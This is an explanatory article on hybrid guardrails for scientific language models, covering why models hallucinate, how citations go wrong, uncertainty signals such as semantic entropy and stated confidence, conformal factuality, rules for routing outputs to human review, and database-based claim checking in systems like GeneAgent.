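# Combining Human Verification and External Checks to Constrain Scientific Language Model Outputs

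## What are hybrid guardrails for scientific language models, and which errors should they stop?

A hybrid guardrail checks a language model's output against at least two kinds of evidence before anyone relies on it. The evidence can come from a measure of the model's uncertainty, from outside databases and papers, or from a person who knows the field. Scientists want such systems because they now use language models to review literature, analyse data, annotate genes and draft papers, and the models sometimes produce false statements or cite papers that don't exist. These errors are usually called hallucinations, meaning fluent output that is false or has no basis in any source.

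The term "guardrail" comes from the wider field of language model safety. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in a model's inputs or outputs and determines whether to act on them to reduce a risk. Much of the field deals with toxic language, privacy and misuse. In science, the main risk is that somebody believes and builds on something untrue.

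### Why language models write falsehoods fluently

A language model is a large neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Developers first pretrain the network by adjusting it on an enormous body of text until it gives high probability to the words that actually follow. To write, the software picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. It doesn't consult a source while doing this unless developers add a search tool. The same process produces both true and false sentences, and the false ones read just as well.

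In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave a title about boosting and online algorithms. DeepSeek gave one about algebraic methods and listed it as Harvard, 2005, and Llama listed its title as MIT, 2007. All three titles were wrong, and none of the models had searched the web.

One might blame mistakes in the training text. The same team, in the peer-reviewed successor to that paper, proved that a pretrained model will err even if every training sentence is true. The argument of Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turns the model into a test of validity. Split all plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Now run this test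 on a mixture, half of it true training text and half errors picked at random, and record how often the test is wrong (err_test). The share of errors in the model's own writing (err) then obeys

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The fraction |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. The bound allows a low error rate when a pattern lets the test separate true from false, as in spelling, but requires a higher one when there is no pattern and the test does little better than chance.

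A further theorem puts a lower bound on the error rate for such arbitrary facts, roughly equal to the share of them that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely miss a country's capital, which appears many times. A link between a gene and a process that one laboratory reported and nobody repeated is presumably more like the birthday than the capital.

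Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that references fit this account badly. A published paper is mentioned on home pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so few references should occur only once, yet models are notorious for inventing them. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same training data. *GhostCite* (2026), a large analysis of citation validity, points to the rigid templates that citations follow, which let a model reproduce the look of a citation without any paper behind it.

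Later stages of training reduce these errors but do not remove them, which Kalai and colleagues blame on scoring. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always answers outscores one that sometimes abstains. They showed the effect on 4,326 factual questions by generating two answers to each and withholding both if they disagreed. With GPT-5, the share of correct answers fell from 49% to 42%, but wrong answers fell from about 44% of the questions to about 14%. The score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones therefore rose from 0.05 to 0.28. An ordinary leaderboard would show this large improvement as a loss, so the experiment establishes that the usual scoring penalises caution. It is harder to say how much of today's hallucination comes from developers chasing those scores.

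Current models do much better, though the figures need careful reading. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly, the highest share. If its net score of 67 is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, it still answers about 12% of questions wrong. Gemini 4 has the lowest "hallucination rate", 4%, but that rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. A model can do well on it by declining to answer, and the very small LFM3-1.7B comes third with 8%.

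### What can be wrong with one sentence

Models often write sentences like the invented example "Gene A is involved in process B (Author, 2021)." A claim is a single checkable statement taken from a longer output, and this sentence contains two. The first is that gene A is involved in process B, and the second is that the cited paper supports this.

A language model may cite a paper that does not exist. It may also cite a real paper with the wrong authors, year, title or identifier, a milder error that *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes from outright invention. An editor can correct a wrong year but has to remove an invented source and any claims that depended on it. By one count, nearly 300 papers published at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 contained invented references.

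The cited paper may also exist but report a different finding. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, divide this failure into nine categories, most of which the gene sentence can illustrate. Author may have found that gene A plays no part in process B (*opposite*) or may have studied gene C (*entity error*). The sentence may omit a condition, such as that the link appeared only in mouse liver cells (*over-generalization*), or narrow a general finding (*over-specific*). The paper may support only part of the sentence (*partial evidence*) or none of it (*no evidence*). The remaining categories are a wrong figure (*numeric error*), a strange paraphrase of a standard term (*tortured phrase*) and *other*.

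The team made most of its wrong citations by having annotators distort correct ones, but it also found a published example of every category except *other*. In one example, a paper stated that a human receptor was not observed in the gut of certain mice, although the study it cited had found the receptor most abundant in the colon. In another, a paper about moths and pheromones was cited for a statement about organic electronics because a fault in the system that resolves paper identifiers had attached it to thousands of unrelated studies. The boundaries between categories are somewhat unclear. Two annotators who labelled the same 49 citations reached a kappa of 0.634, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

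A correct citation does not guarantee a correct fact. The cited paper may really have reported the link, but the result may conflict with what specialists have since recorded in Gene Ontology, a curated database of what genes do. A database used as the standard for a check is called a trusted database. Models also make mistakes when matching terms to database entries. According to *Artificial Intelligence agents for biological research*, a survey by Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), models often recognise a symptom in a text but attach the wrong identifier from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of clinical traits.

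Outdated claims are a separate problem. A model's built-in knowledge stops at its last training run, and its output doesn't show which statements are out of date. Qi and colleagues cite an assessment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, still gave outdated advice on genetic counselling. Such claims are hard to catch because they were once right, so they pass checks that the reference exists and that the paper supports the claim. A similar problem arises when two good studies conflict and the model presents one of them as settled.

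Finally, a model may draw a false conclusion from a true statement. If gene A is involved in process B, it does not follow that blocking gene A will stop process B, since another gene may do the same job. Applying sound advice to a new setting can cause the same kind of error. Pantha, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Guardrailing Large Language Models for Science*, give the example of farming recommendations that work in a temperate region but ruin crops in an arid one.

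### Which check can reach which error

An internal signal is a measure of uncertainty computed from the model's own probabilities or from repeated answers, as in the two-answer precaution with GPT-5. It needs no database, so it works on any topic, but it can miss a falsehood that the model repeats consistently. An external check compares a claim or reference with a source outside the model, for instance by looking up a citation in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. In human verification, a person reviews the output and can correct or reject it before use.

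The table gives what each could reach if it worked as intended. It is a matter of reasoning, with no measurements behind it.

| Error | Internal signal | External check | Human verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper does not exist | Sometimes: invented details may change from one answer to the next | Yes, by lookup in an index | Yes, by searching |
| The paper exists but its authors found something else | Weakly: a steady answer is no evidence of what the paper contains | Yes, given the paper's text | Yes, by reading the paper |
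| The fact contradicts curated knowledge | Only if the answers vary | Yes, where a database covers the topic | Yes, for a specialist |
| The fact is out of date | Hardly: old facts can be very steady | Yes, if the source is itself current | Yes, for someone who follows the field |
| The inference fails | Only if the reasoning varies | Rarely: a new conclusion has no entry to compare it with | Yes, for a specialist |

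The entries in the human column, which looks the strongest, assume a reviewer who has enough time and knowledge and resists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. Databases help least with new inferences (the bottom row), even though these are often what a scientist wants from the model.

A failed lookup suits a hard guardrail, a yes-or-no rule that stops the output, while a doubt score suits a soft guardrail, which flags the output for attention but lets it through. Routing is the rule that determines which outputs pass, which the system blocks and which go to a person.

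### The white-box, black-box and gray-box scheme

In November 2024, Pantha and colleagues published a way of sorting guardrails into three groups. They adapted it from a classification of attacks on models based on how much of the model an attacker can see. White-box guardrails work inside the model. Developers retrain it, change its architecture or read its confidence scores. Black-box guardrails leave the model unchanged and act on its output through filters, rules and external fact-checking. Gray-box guardrails combine the two approaches. The team puts human review in this group, along with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes from documents fetched for the question.

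In their account, each group has drawbacks. White-box methods give the most control but need expertise, data and computing power that small organisations may lack. Black-box methods are easy to add to an existing model, but they slow it down and are only as good as their rules. Gray-box methods are flexible but can use a lot of resources.

How to classify human review and retrieval is debatable. A person can review finished text, and a system can add retrieved documents to the question, without access to the model's internals. Sorting guardrails by access helps engineers see what is possible with a closed commercial model, but it is less useful for predicting which errors get caught, because that depends on where the evidence comes from. Retrieval also changes how the model writes without verifying the result, so the model can still misreport a document it has just received.

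The team also matched its methods to twelve desirable properties, such as attribution, consistency and sensitivity to time. Human review covers nine of the twelve, retrieval four, external fact-checking two and confidence scoring one. Each entry cites earlier literature, and all nine for human review cite the same reference, so the counts don't rank the methods. The paper proposes the scheme but leaves testing it in real scientific work to future research.

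According to NASA IMPACT's *General safety + science-specific guardrails*, NASA's project on AI agents for science already includes a tool called FactReasoner, which splits an agent's output into claims, scores the evidence for each and flags unsupported ones before the user sees them. A second tool uses a language model to classify and explain the risks in an output. The description includes no error rates for either tool.

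### How to measure a check

Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong, and a check flags some of them. The counts here are invented.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of claims that are wrong before any check, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The detection rate is the share of wrong claims that the check flags, here 80 in 100, or 80%. A false alarm is a correct claim that the check flags as wrong, which happens here to 90 of the 900 correct claims, or 10%. So even with an 80% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate, the check flags more correct claims than wrong ones, and a reviewer who works through all 170 flags will find 80 errors.

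The chance that a flagged claim is actually wrong depends heavily on the base rate of errors. If only 2% of the claims were wrong, the same check would flag 114 claims, and 16 of those would be errors. The base rate is much higher for citations in medical journals. Liu and colleagues quote a 2015 systematic review that found a total quotation error rate of 25.4%, meaning that the cited work did not support the statement, although individual studies ranged from 6.7% to over 80%. At 25.4%, nearly three quarters of the flags would be right, but about 7% of the claims that passed would still be wrong.

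Test sets often contain far more errors than ordinary text. In the collection Liu and colleagues built, 65% of the citations are wrong, and on a set like that, 94% of the same check's flags would be correct.

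## How does a system decide which outputs to doubt?

A soft guardrail needs a score that ranks outputs by how likely they are to be wrong. The model that wrote the outputs is the easiest source of such a score. Its word probabilities, the variation between its answers to a repeated question, and its stated confidence all provide some information about errors.

### Token entropy

The units to which a language model assigns probabilities are tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The entropy of the candidate tokens' probabilities, *p*, at one position measures how widely they spread:

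$$H = -\sum p \log p$$

Entropy is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Four candidate tokens at 25% each give an entropy of 1.39 nats. If one candidate has 97% and three others have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17 nats. Entropy is therefore higher when the probability is spread across several tokens than when one token dominates.

Token probabilities are most useful for identifying doubtful answers when the whole answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) covers 2,487 US medical exam questions and models up to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-70b. Nearly all the probability was usually on one option when a model chose correctly, but it was often spread over several when the model chose wrongly.

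In free text, token entropy mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts. "Gene A regulates process B" and "process B is under the control of gene A" state the same fact, so a model that gives both wordings similar probability has high token entropy even if it has no uncertainty about the biology. A long sentence may also contain one uncertain gene name among thirty predictable words, and averaging entropy over the sentence will hide that uncertainty.

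### Semantic entropy and self-consistency

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with the wording problem by computing entropy over meanings. Their system asks the model the same question about ten times, at a setting that lets the answers vary. A language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. Finally, the system adds up the probability of each group, C<sub>i</sub>, and computes

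$$SE = -\sum_i P(C_i)\log P(C_i)$$

Some commercial models do not provide their probabilities. For these, the system can use the share of answers in each group instead, and this "discrete" version performs about as well.

One of the team's examples is sotorasib, a cancer drug that targets a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. Asked for the target, a model sometimes answered G12C and sometimes G12D, a different mutant. Suppose that out of ten answers, seven name G12C, two name G12D and one names some other protein (the counts are invented). Then

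$$SE = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

The maximum semantic entropy for ten answers is 2.30 nats, reached when no two agree. If all ten answers name G12D, they form one group with a probability of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the semantic entropy is 0. The model would get the same score if all ten answers were right.

Self-consistency, a simpler related method, measures confidence as the share of repeated answers that agree with the main one, here 0.7. It assumes that correct answers tend to be more stable, a premise *HalluScan* (2026) states in a review of detection methods. SelfCheckGPT, a tool from 2023, applies the idea to whole passages by measuring how much several versions differ. Unlike entropy, the share of agreeing answers doesn't reflect how the dissenting answers divide. Splits of 7–3 and 7–1–1–1 both give a share of 0.7, but their entropies are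 0.61 and 0.94 nats.

For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the average entropy over its questions. The same procedure could score each claim in a paragraph about genes, but it would require many extra calls to the model.

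Researchers usually grade such signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, with one question set from the life sciences, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and ordinary entropy 0.691. The models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, all from 2023. When one model was asked repeatedly about the protein STARD10, it described a different function each time, and the high entropy correctly marked the answer as unreliable. The method also raised a false alarm when its grouping step treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers.

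Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, tested the discrete version on 706 questions about medical images. GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4.1 (2025) answered each question 15 times, and the system withheld the answer if the entropy exceeded 0.3 (about 0.69 nats, since the team used base-10 logarithms). GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all the questions to 76.3% on the 334 that still got an answer. GPT-4.1 kept 499 questions, and its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 63.8% according to the paper's summary. The 63.8% looks like a mistake, because the results for the two sets of images combine to 68.3%, which matches the paper's reported gain of 13.5 points.

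By these counts, the filter caught about 77% of GPT-4o's wrong answers and withheld 30% of its correct ones. For GPT-4.1, it caught only about 50% of the wrong answers and withheld 12% of the correct ones. GPT-4.1, the newer model, was barely more accurate but repeated its answers far more often, which left less variation for the filter to detect. The filter did worst on questions about abnormalities in the images, where it was most needed. GPT-4.1 got 12.8% of these questions right, and only three of the 31 answers that passed the filter were correct.

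### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. They said from the start that it would not help with errors a model has learned from its training data. How much this limit matters depends on how many errors are learned.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted self-consistent errors, which they defined as cases where the model's main answer was wrong and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as it. As Qwen and Llama models increased in size, errors that varied across samples became much rarer on SciQ, a set of science questions, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. A higher proportion of the errors left in better models may therefore be ones that can't be detected by repeated sampling.

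On SciQ, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.88 for the varying errors of four models and between 0.36 and 0.54 for the self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost by definition, because an error that never varies has an entropy of about zero. Other signals also weakened on self-consistent errors, which is more informative. For Llama 3.1-8b, the AUROC of token probabilities fell from 0.82 to 0.63. Semantic entropy also does poorly on popular misconceptions, which models pick up from human writing. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that it scored just 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a test made of such misconceptions.

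A second model can help, since different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of a second model as it read the first model's answer. Combining that probe with one trained on the first model raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1-8b's self-consistent science errors from 0.79 to 0.87. The method needs labelled examples and access to the internal activity of at least one model, and it can't catch a mistake that both models share.

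A low-entropy output can still be wrong. High entropy doesn't prove an error either, since a question may have several good answers. In one drug-safety study, higher entropy was even associated with better output.

### Whether stated confidence is reliable

A system can also prompt the model to rate its confidence in its answers. With the older models, these ratings were nearly useless. In the study of US medical exam questions, every model rated its confidence above 80 out of 100, whether its answers were right or wrong.

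Newer models do better on this kind of question. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, put 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, to six models and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. They measured calibration, which is good when, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error sorts *n* answers into bins B<sub>m</sub> by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

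$$ECE = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 had nearly the same accuracy as GPT-5 but a larger calibration error, because it was overconfident. The medical field mattered more than the model. Across all six models, the average error was 0.041 for skin conditions and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. A single figure for medicine would hide that difference. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 leading models on 200 questions, also found that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Two of the 15 models beat the human tester.

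A model can rank its answers well by how likely they are to be right and still be poorly calibrated. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) compared several uncertainty signals in ten open models on 1,810 clinical questions and found semantic entropy the best overall. With that signal, the small Llama-3.2-3B separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than any other model, yet was among the worst calibrated.

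A model's confidence can help rank its outputs even when its probabilities are much too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They then had it attempt them all. After they removed conjectures that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it settled only nine, or 10.3%. Its ranking was still informative, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. These rates are rough because there were only nine successes, and forecasting success before an attempt is harder than judging a finished answer.

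Models can also be overconfident after they answer. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% on answers that were right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the plain version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

Overconfidence gets worse when questions are hard or information is missing, and both conditions are common in research. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that overconfidence grew as questions got harder. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did better overall, with an average correlation of 0.94 between their confidence and their accuracy, against 0.48 for other models. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that on 500 medical questions, confidence hardly fell when clinical details were removed,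 so confident errors increased. Developers can reduce overconfidence through training. After the training described in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), most of a model's remaining errors came with low stated confidence.

### Specialist questions

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying recent result for scientific use. It tests whether a system could save effort by fetching documents only when the model seemed unsure. The main model, Qwen2.5-32B from 2024, answered 500 questions from each of three biomedical tests. The confidence signal was the gap in probability between the model's top two answer options.

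| Test | Accuracy without documents | Accuracy with documents | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing questions | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| Broader health and biology questions | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| Specialist questions | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

On the specialist questions, where documents helped most, the model's confidence did not indicate which answers were wrong. The team then tried five signals on 200 of these questions. Token entropy and stated confidence both scored 0.39, which is worse than chance. Self-consistency over five samples scored 0.52, because the model often gave the same wrong answer every time. Methods for correcting miscalibrated scores didn't help either, because they only rescale an existing ranking.

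The model's low accuracy partly explains this result. Each specialist question had ten options, so a model that gets 14.8% right is doing little better than guessing, and no signal can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. But the team also tested the stated confidence of five large models from 2026, which got between 30.5% and 57.5% of the specialist questions right. Qwen3.7-Plus had the highest AUROC, at 0.614. GLM-5.1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Kimi-K2.6 scored between 0.49 and 0.54, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.41. Each figure is based on 200 questions, so chance could shift it by several hundredths. Even so, none of the five models provides a signal that one would want to use for a decision about a patient or an experiment.

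Their results on the easier questions are less clear. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 0.54 on the licensing questions, but it got 96% of them right, so that score depends on how it ranked just eight wrong answers. The team also didn't test the strongest closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For now, stated confidence can help sort answers to familiar questions, but it shouldn't be read as a literal probability, and on specialist questions it may not even help with sorting.

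### Conformal factuality

None of these scores determines a cut-off, so a system could withhold claims below 0.5 or below 0.9. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set the cut-off with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to turn any score into a guarantee.

The system first splits an output into claims and scores each one, for instance by counting how many of five fresh answers contain it. People who can judge the facts then label the claims in a set of example outputs as supported or unsupported. For each example, the system finds the lowest score threshold that leaves only supported claims. Suppose an output has six claims, which appear in 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 of the fresh answers, and only the claim that scores 3 is false. The lowest safe threshold is then 4, which removes the false claim but also the two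 true claims that score 2 and 1.

With *n* labelled examples and a tolerated failure rate α, the system sorts the *n* thresholds from lowest to highest and picks the one at position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 50 examples and a failure rate of 20%, that is the 41st. It then deletes every claim in a new output that scores below this threshold and joins the rest into a text. The guarantee is

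$$P(\text{every remaining claim is supported}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

This guarantee covers the whole output, which is stricter than guaranteeing that 80% of the claims are right. But it holds only on average, over many outputs and many possible sets of examples. An unlucky set can give a worse result. In the experiments, which used small sets, the share of fully correct outputs typically varied by about nine percentage points.

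With GPT-4, the method raised the share of biographies free of false claims from about 25% to about 80%, but it removed roughly half of all claims. On mathematics problems, it gained about 15 points and removed only about 10% of the claims, because the score separated good steps from bad ones more cleanly. Mathematical steps depend on one another, though, so deleting one can leave the next unsupported. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to such chains of reasoning.

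An output with no claims left counts as correct, so the guarantee can hold even when the system is useless. Self-consistent errors make this more likely, because any threshold that removes a false claim found in all five fresh answers also removes every other claim. Once more than a share α of the labelled outputs contain such a false claim, the method can meet the guarantee only by returning empty outputs.

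The guarantee also assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning they come from the same mix, in no special order. A threshold set on well-studied human genes therefore carries no guarantee for an obscure microbe. This limit matters in practice, because in work by She and colleagues the link between confidence and correctness held on licensing questions but vanished on specialist ones. Each new field needs its own examples, labelled by people who can label them correctly. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 outputs for each of their three tasks themselves, after finding extensive errors in earlier labels by paid crowd-workers.

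### When to send an output to a person

A doubt score alone can't determine who should look at an output, because some errors are harmless and reviewers miss some of what they see. A sensible routing rule is to send an output to a person when

$$p \times L \times d > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *L* the harm if the error gets through, *d* the reviewer's detection rate and *c* the cost of the review. The left side is the harm that a review would prevent on average. The figures below are illustrative. They assume that a review costs 20 dollars and that the reviewer catches 80% of errors.

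| Output | Chance of error | Harm if wrong | Harm prevented by review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background sentence in a draft | 10% | 100 dollars | 8 dollars | Pass |
| Gene link that determines the next experiment | 10% | 2,000 dollars | 160 dollars | Review |
| Textbook fact behind the same experiment | 0.5% | 2,000 dollars | 8 dollars | Pass |

The first two outputs are equally doubtful, but only one is worth a reviewer's time. The reviewer's detection rate matters just as much. If the reviewer caught only 5% of errors like the one in the gene link, a review would prevent 10 dollars of harm, which is less than it costs. The output would still be as risky as before, so the system should block it or look for better evidence.

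The rule needs an accurate probability of error, and a model's overconfidence can lead to skipping reviews that are worth doing. Suppose an output would cause 1,000 dollars of harm if wrong, and the reviewer is the same. At GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence of 98%, a review would prevent 16 dollars of harm on average, so the output passes without review. At its actual accuracy of 82%, a review would prevent 144 dollars on average, so the output should go to a person.

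Labelled answers can correct miscalibrated confidence scores if outputs with higher scores are right more often. In the study of conjectures, forecasts between 80% and 89% came true 37.5% of the time and those between 50% and 59% only 4.8% of the time, so an operator could replace the stated figures with the observed ones. If the scores don't separate right outputs from wrong ones at all, the correction gives every output the same probability, and the rule sends either all or none of the outputs with equal stakes to a person. She and colleagues found the same problem with retrieval on specialist questions, where the best threshold fetched documents every time.

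Operators also have to review a random sample of the outputs that pass. Otherwise they won't know how many errors passed because the model repeated them consistently.

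## How is a factual claim checked against a trusted database, and when does the database mislead?

A trusted database can expose an error that a model repeats every time, even though the model's outputs alone would not reveal it. A checking system extracts individual claims from the model's text, identifies the genes, compounds or other entities in each one, and looks up those entities in the database. It then compares the claim with the record and gives a verdict. Some systems also have the model revise its text.

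### GeneAgent, step by step

Experiments in genomics often produce a list of genes that seem to act together, and researchers want to know which process the genes share. The usual method, enrichment analysis, tests whether the list contains more genes from a known category than chance would explain. It is less useful when the list barely overlaps with any known category. Biologists have therefore tried language models, which will suggest a name for any list, though the name may be wrong.

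*GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which GPT-4 (June 2023 version) names the process and then checks the name against 18 biomedical databases. It first proposes a name and writes several paragraphs about what the genes do. It then turns the name into claims, for example that ERBB2, ERBB4, FGFR2, FGFR4, HRAS and KRAS are involved in RTK signalling, a route by which cells pass on growth signals.

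A checking module extracts the gene symbols and the process name from each claim and uses the symbols to query the databases through four interfaces.

| Interface | Databases | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| g:Profiler | 8, including Gene Ontology, KEGG and Reactome | The top five enriched terms for the list |
| Enrichr | 4 pathway collections | The top five pathway names |
| E-utils | 2, the US government's Gene and PubMed | Information about single genes |
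| AgentAPI, built by the team | 4, on diseases, protein domains, protein interactions and complexes | The ten most relevant entries |

The module compares these results with the claim, labels the claim "supported", "partially supported" or "refuted", and reports its evidence. GPT-4 keeps or changes the name based on the report and adjusts its paragraphs to match. The module then checks the name again, along with claims from the paragraphs, and GPT-4 writes the final answer from this second report.

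The team tested GeneAgent on gene lists with known names. Many of these lists come from the same databases that GeneAgent consults, so the team masked some sources. For 1,000 lists from Gene Ontology, it switched off g:Profiler, which could have returned the right name directly. For 56 lists from MSigDB, a collection of gene sets, it removed the MSigDB library from Enrichr. Another 50 lists came from NeST, a map of protein systems in cancer, and needed no masking.

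### What the checks changed

GeneAgent extracted 15,903 claims from its answers for the 1,106 lists. The module supported 84% of them, partially supported 1% and refuted 8%. It gave no clear decision on 7% and could not check 0.4% because they named no gene. The answers for 794 lists contained unsupported claims, and GeneAgent revised 703 of those answers.

On average, the revised names were only slightly closer to the true ones. The team measured closeness with MedCPT, a model that turns biomedical phrases into vectors, so that two phrases with the same meaning score near 1.

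| Source of the lists | Mean similarity, GPT-4 alone | Mean similarity, GeneAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | 0.689 | 0.705 |
| NeST | 0.708 | 0.761 |
| MSigDB | 0.722 | 0.736 |

The gain was largest for NeST, the only group without masking, so the checks may help somewhat more in ordinary use. The improvement was also larger among the highest scores than on average. GeneAgent scored above 0.9 on 170 lists, against 104 for GPT-4 alone, and a score that high usually means the name differs from the correct one only in a minor detail. Scores between 0.7 and 0.9 tend to mean the name is too broad. Among the Gene Ontology lists, 303 of the 402 names in that range were closer to a broader term than to the correct one.

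Some of the other results are partly circular. When GPT-4 summarised the MSigDB lists using the verification reports, 80.7% of its terms matched the standard, compared with 56.0% without them. The standard was g:Profiler's own list of significant terms, and g:Profiler was also one of the sources for the reports. In a trial on seven lists from mouse melanoma cells, two of GeneAgent's names matched the correct ones exactly. Both were names of KEGG pathways, which GeneAgent can look up, and the paper's masking rules do not cover KEGG.

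Human annotators reviewed the module's verdicts on 132 claims from ten NeST lists and judged 122 of them (92%) correct. They checked whether each verdict followed from the evidence the module had retrieved, so the figure measures how well GPT-4 read the records. A verdict could pass even if the record was wrong or incomplete.

### Claims with a single right value

Claims about chemistry are easier to check against a database than claims about gene function. A compound has one molecular formula, so a claimed formula is wrong if the database lists a different one. But a gene can take part in many processes, so a database that lists three of them doesn't rule out a fourth.

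Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, tested database checks on 528 questions about molecules and crystals. Their program uses fixed text patterns to extract formulas, crystal symmetries and energies from a model's answer. It checks these against PubChem (a public database of compounds), the Materials Project (which holds calculated properties of crystals) and a third reference collection, starting with the tests that take the least work. About 41% of the checkable claims needed only a check that the formula or structure was written correctly, 49% needed a lookup of the compound or crystal, and 10% needed a comparison with a tabulated property. When the program finds an error, it gives the model the reference value and prompts it again.

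| Model | Wrong formulas before | Wrong formulas after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 1% |

Correcting formulas against a database reduced the share that were wrong from 22% to 4% across the four models. Nearly all of the improvement came from the two open models, and the changes for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were too small to distinguish from chance. Before correction, the models made no errors on the best-known compounds but got 58% of the formulas wrong for the most recent ones. Having the models criticise their own answers without a database didn't help. On formation energies, it made 55 correct answers wrong and fixed 35 wrong ones.

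Polat and colleagues also derived how much a check of this kind can achieve. Let *e*<sub>0</sub> be the share of answers that are wrong at the start, *d* the detection rate and *r* the share of detected errors that the model then repairs. Let *f* be the false alarm rate and *b* the share of false alarms that lead the model to spoil a correct answer. The share of wrong answers afterwards is

$$e_1 = e_0(1 - dr) + (1 - e_0)fb$$

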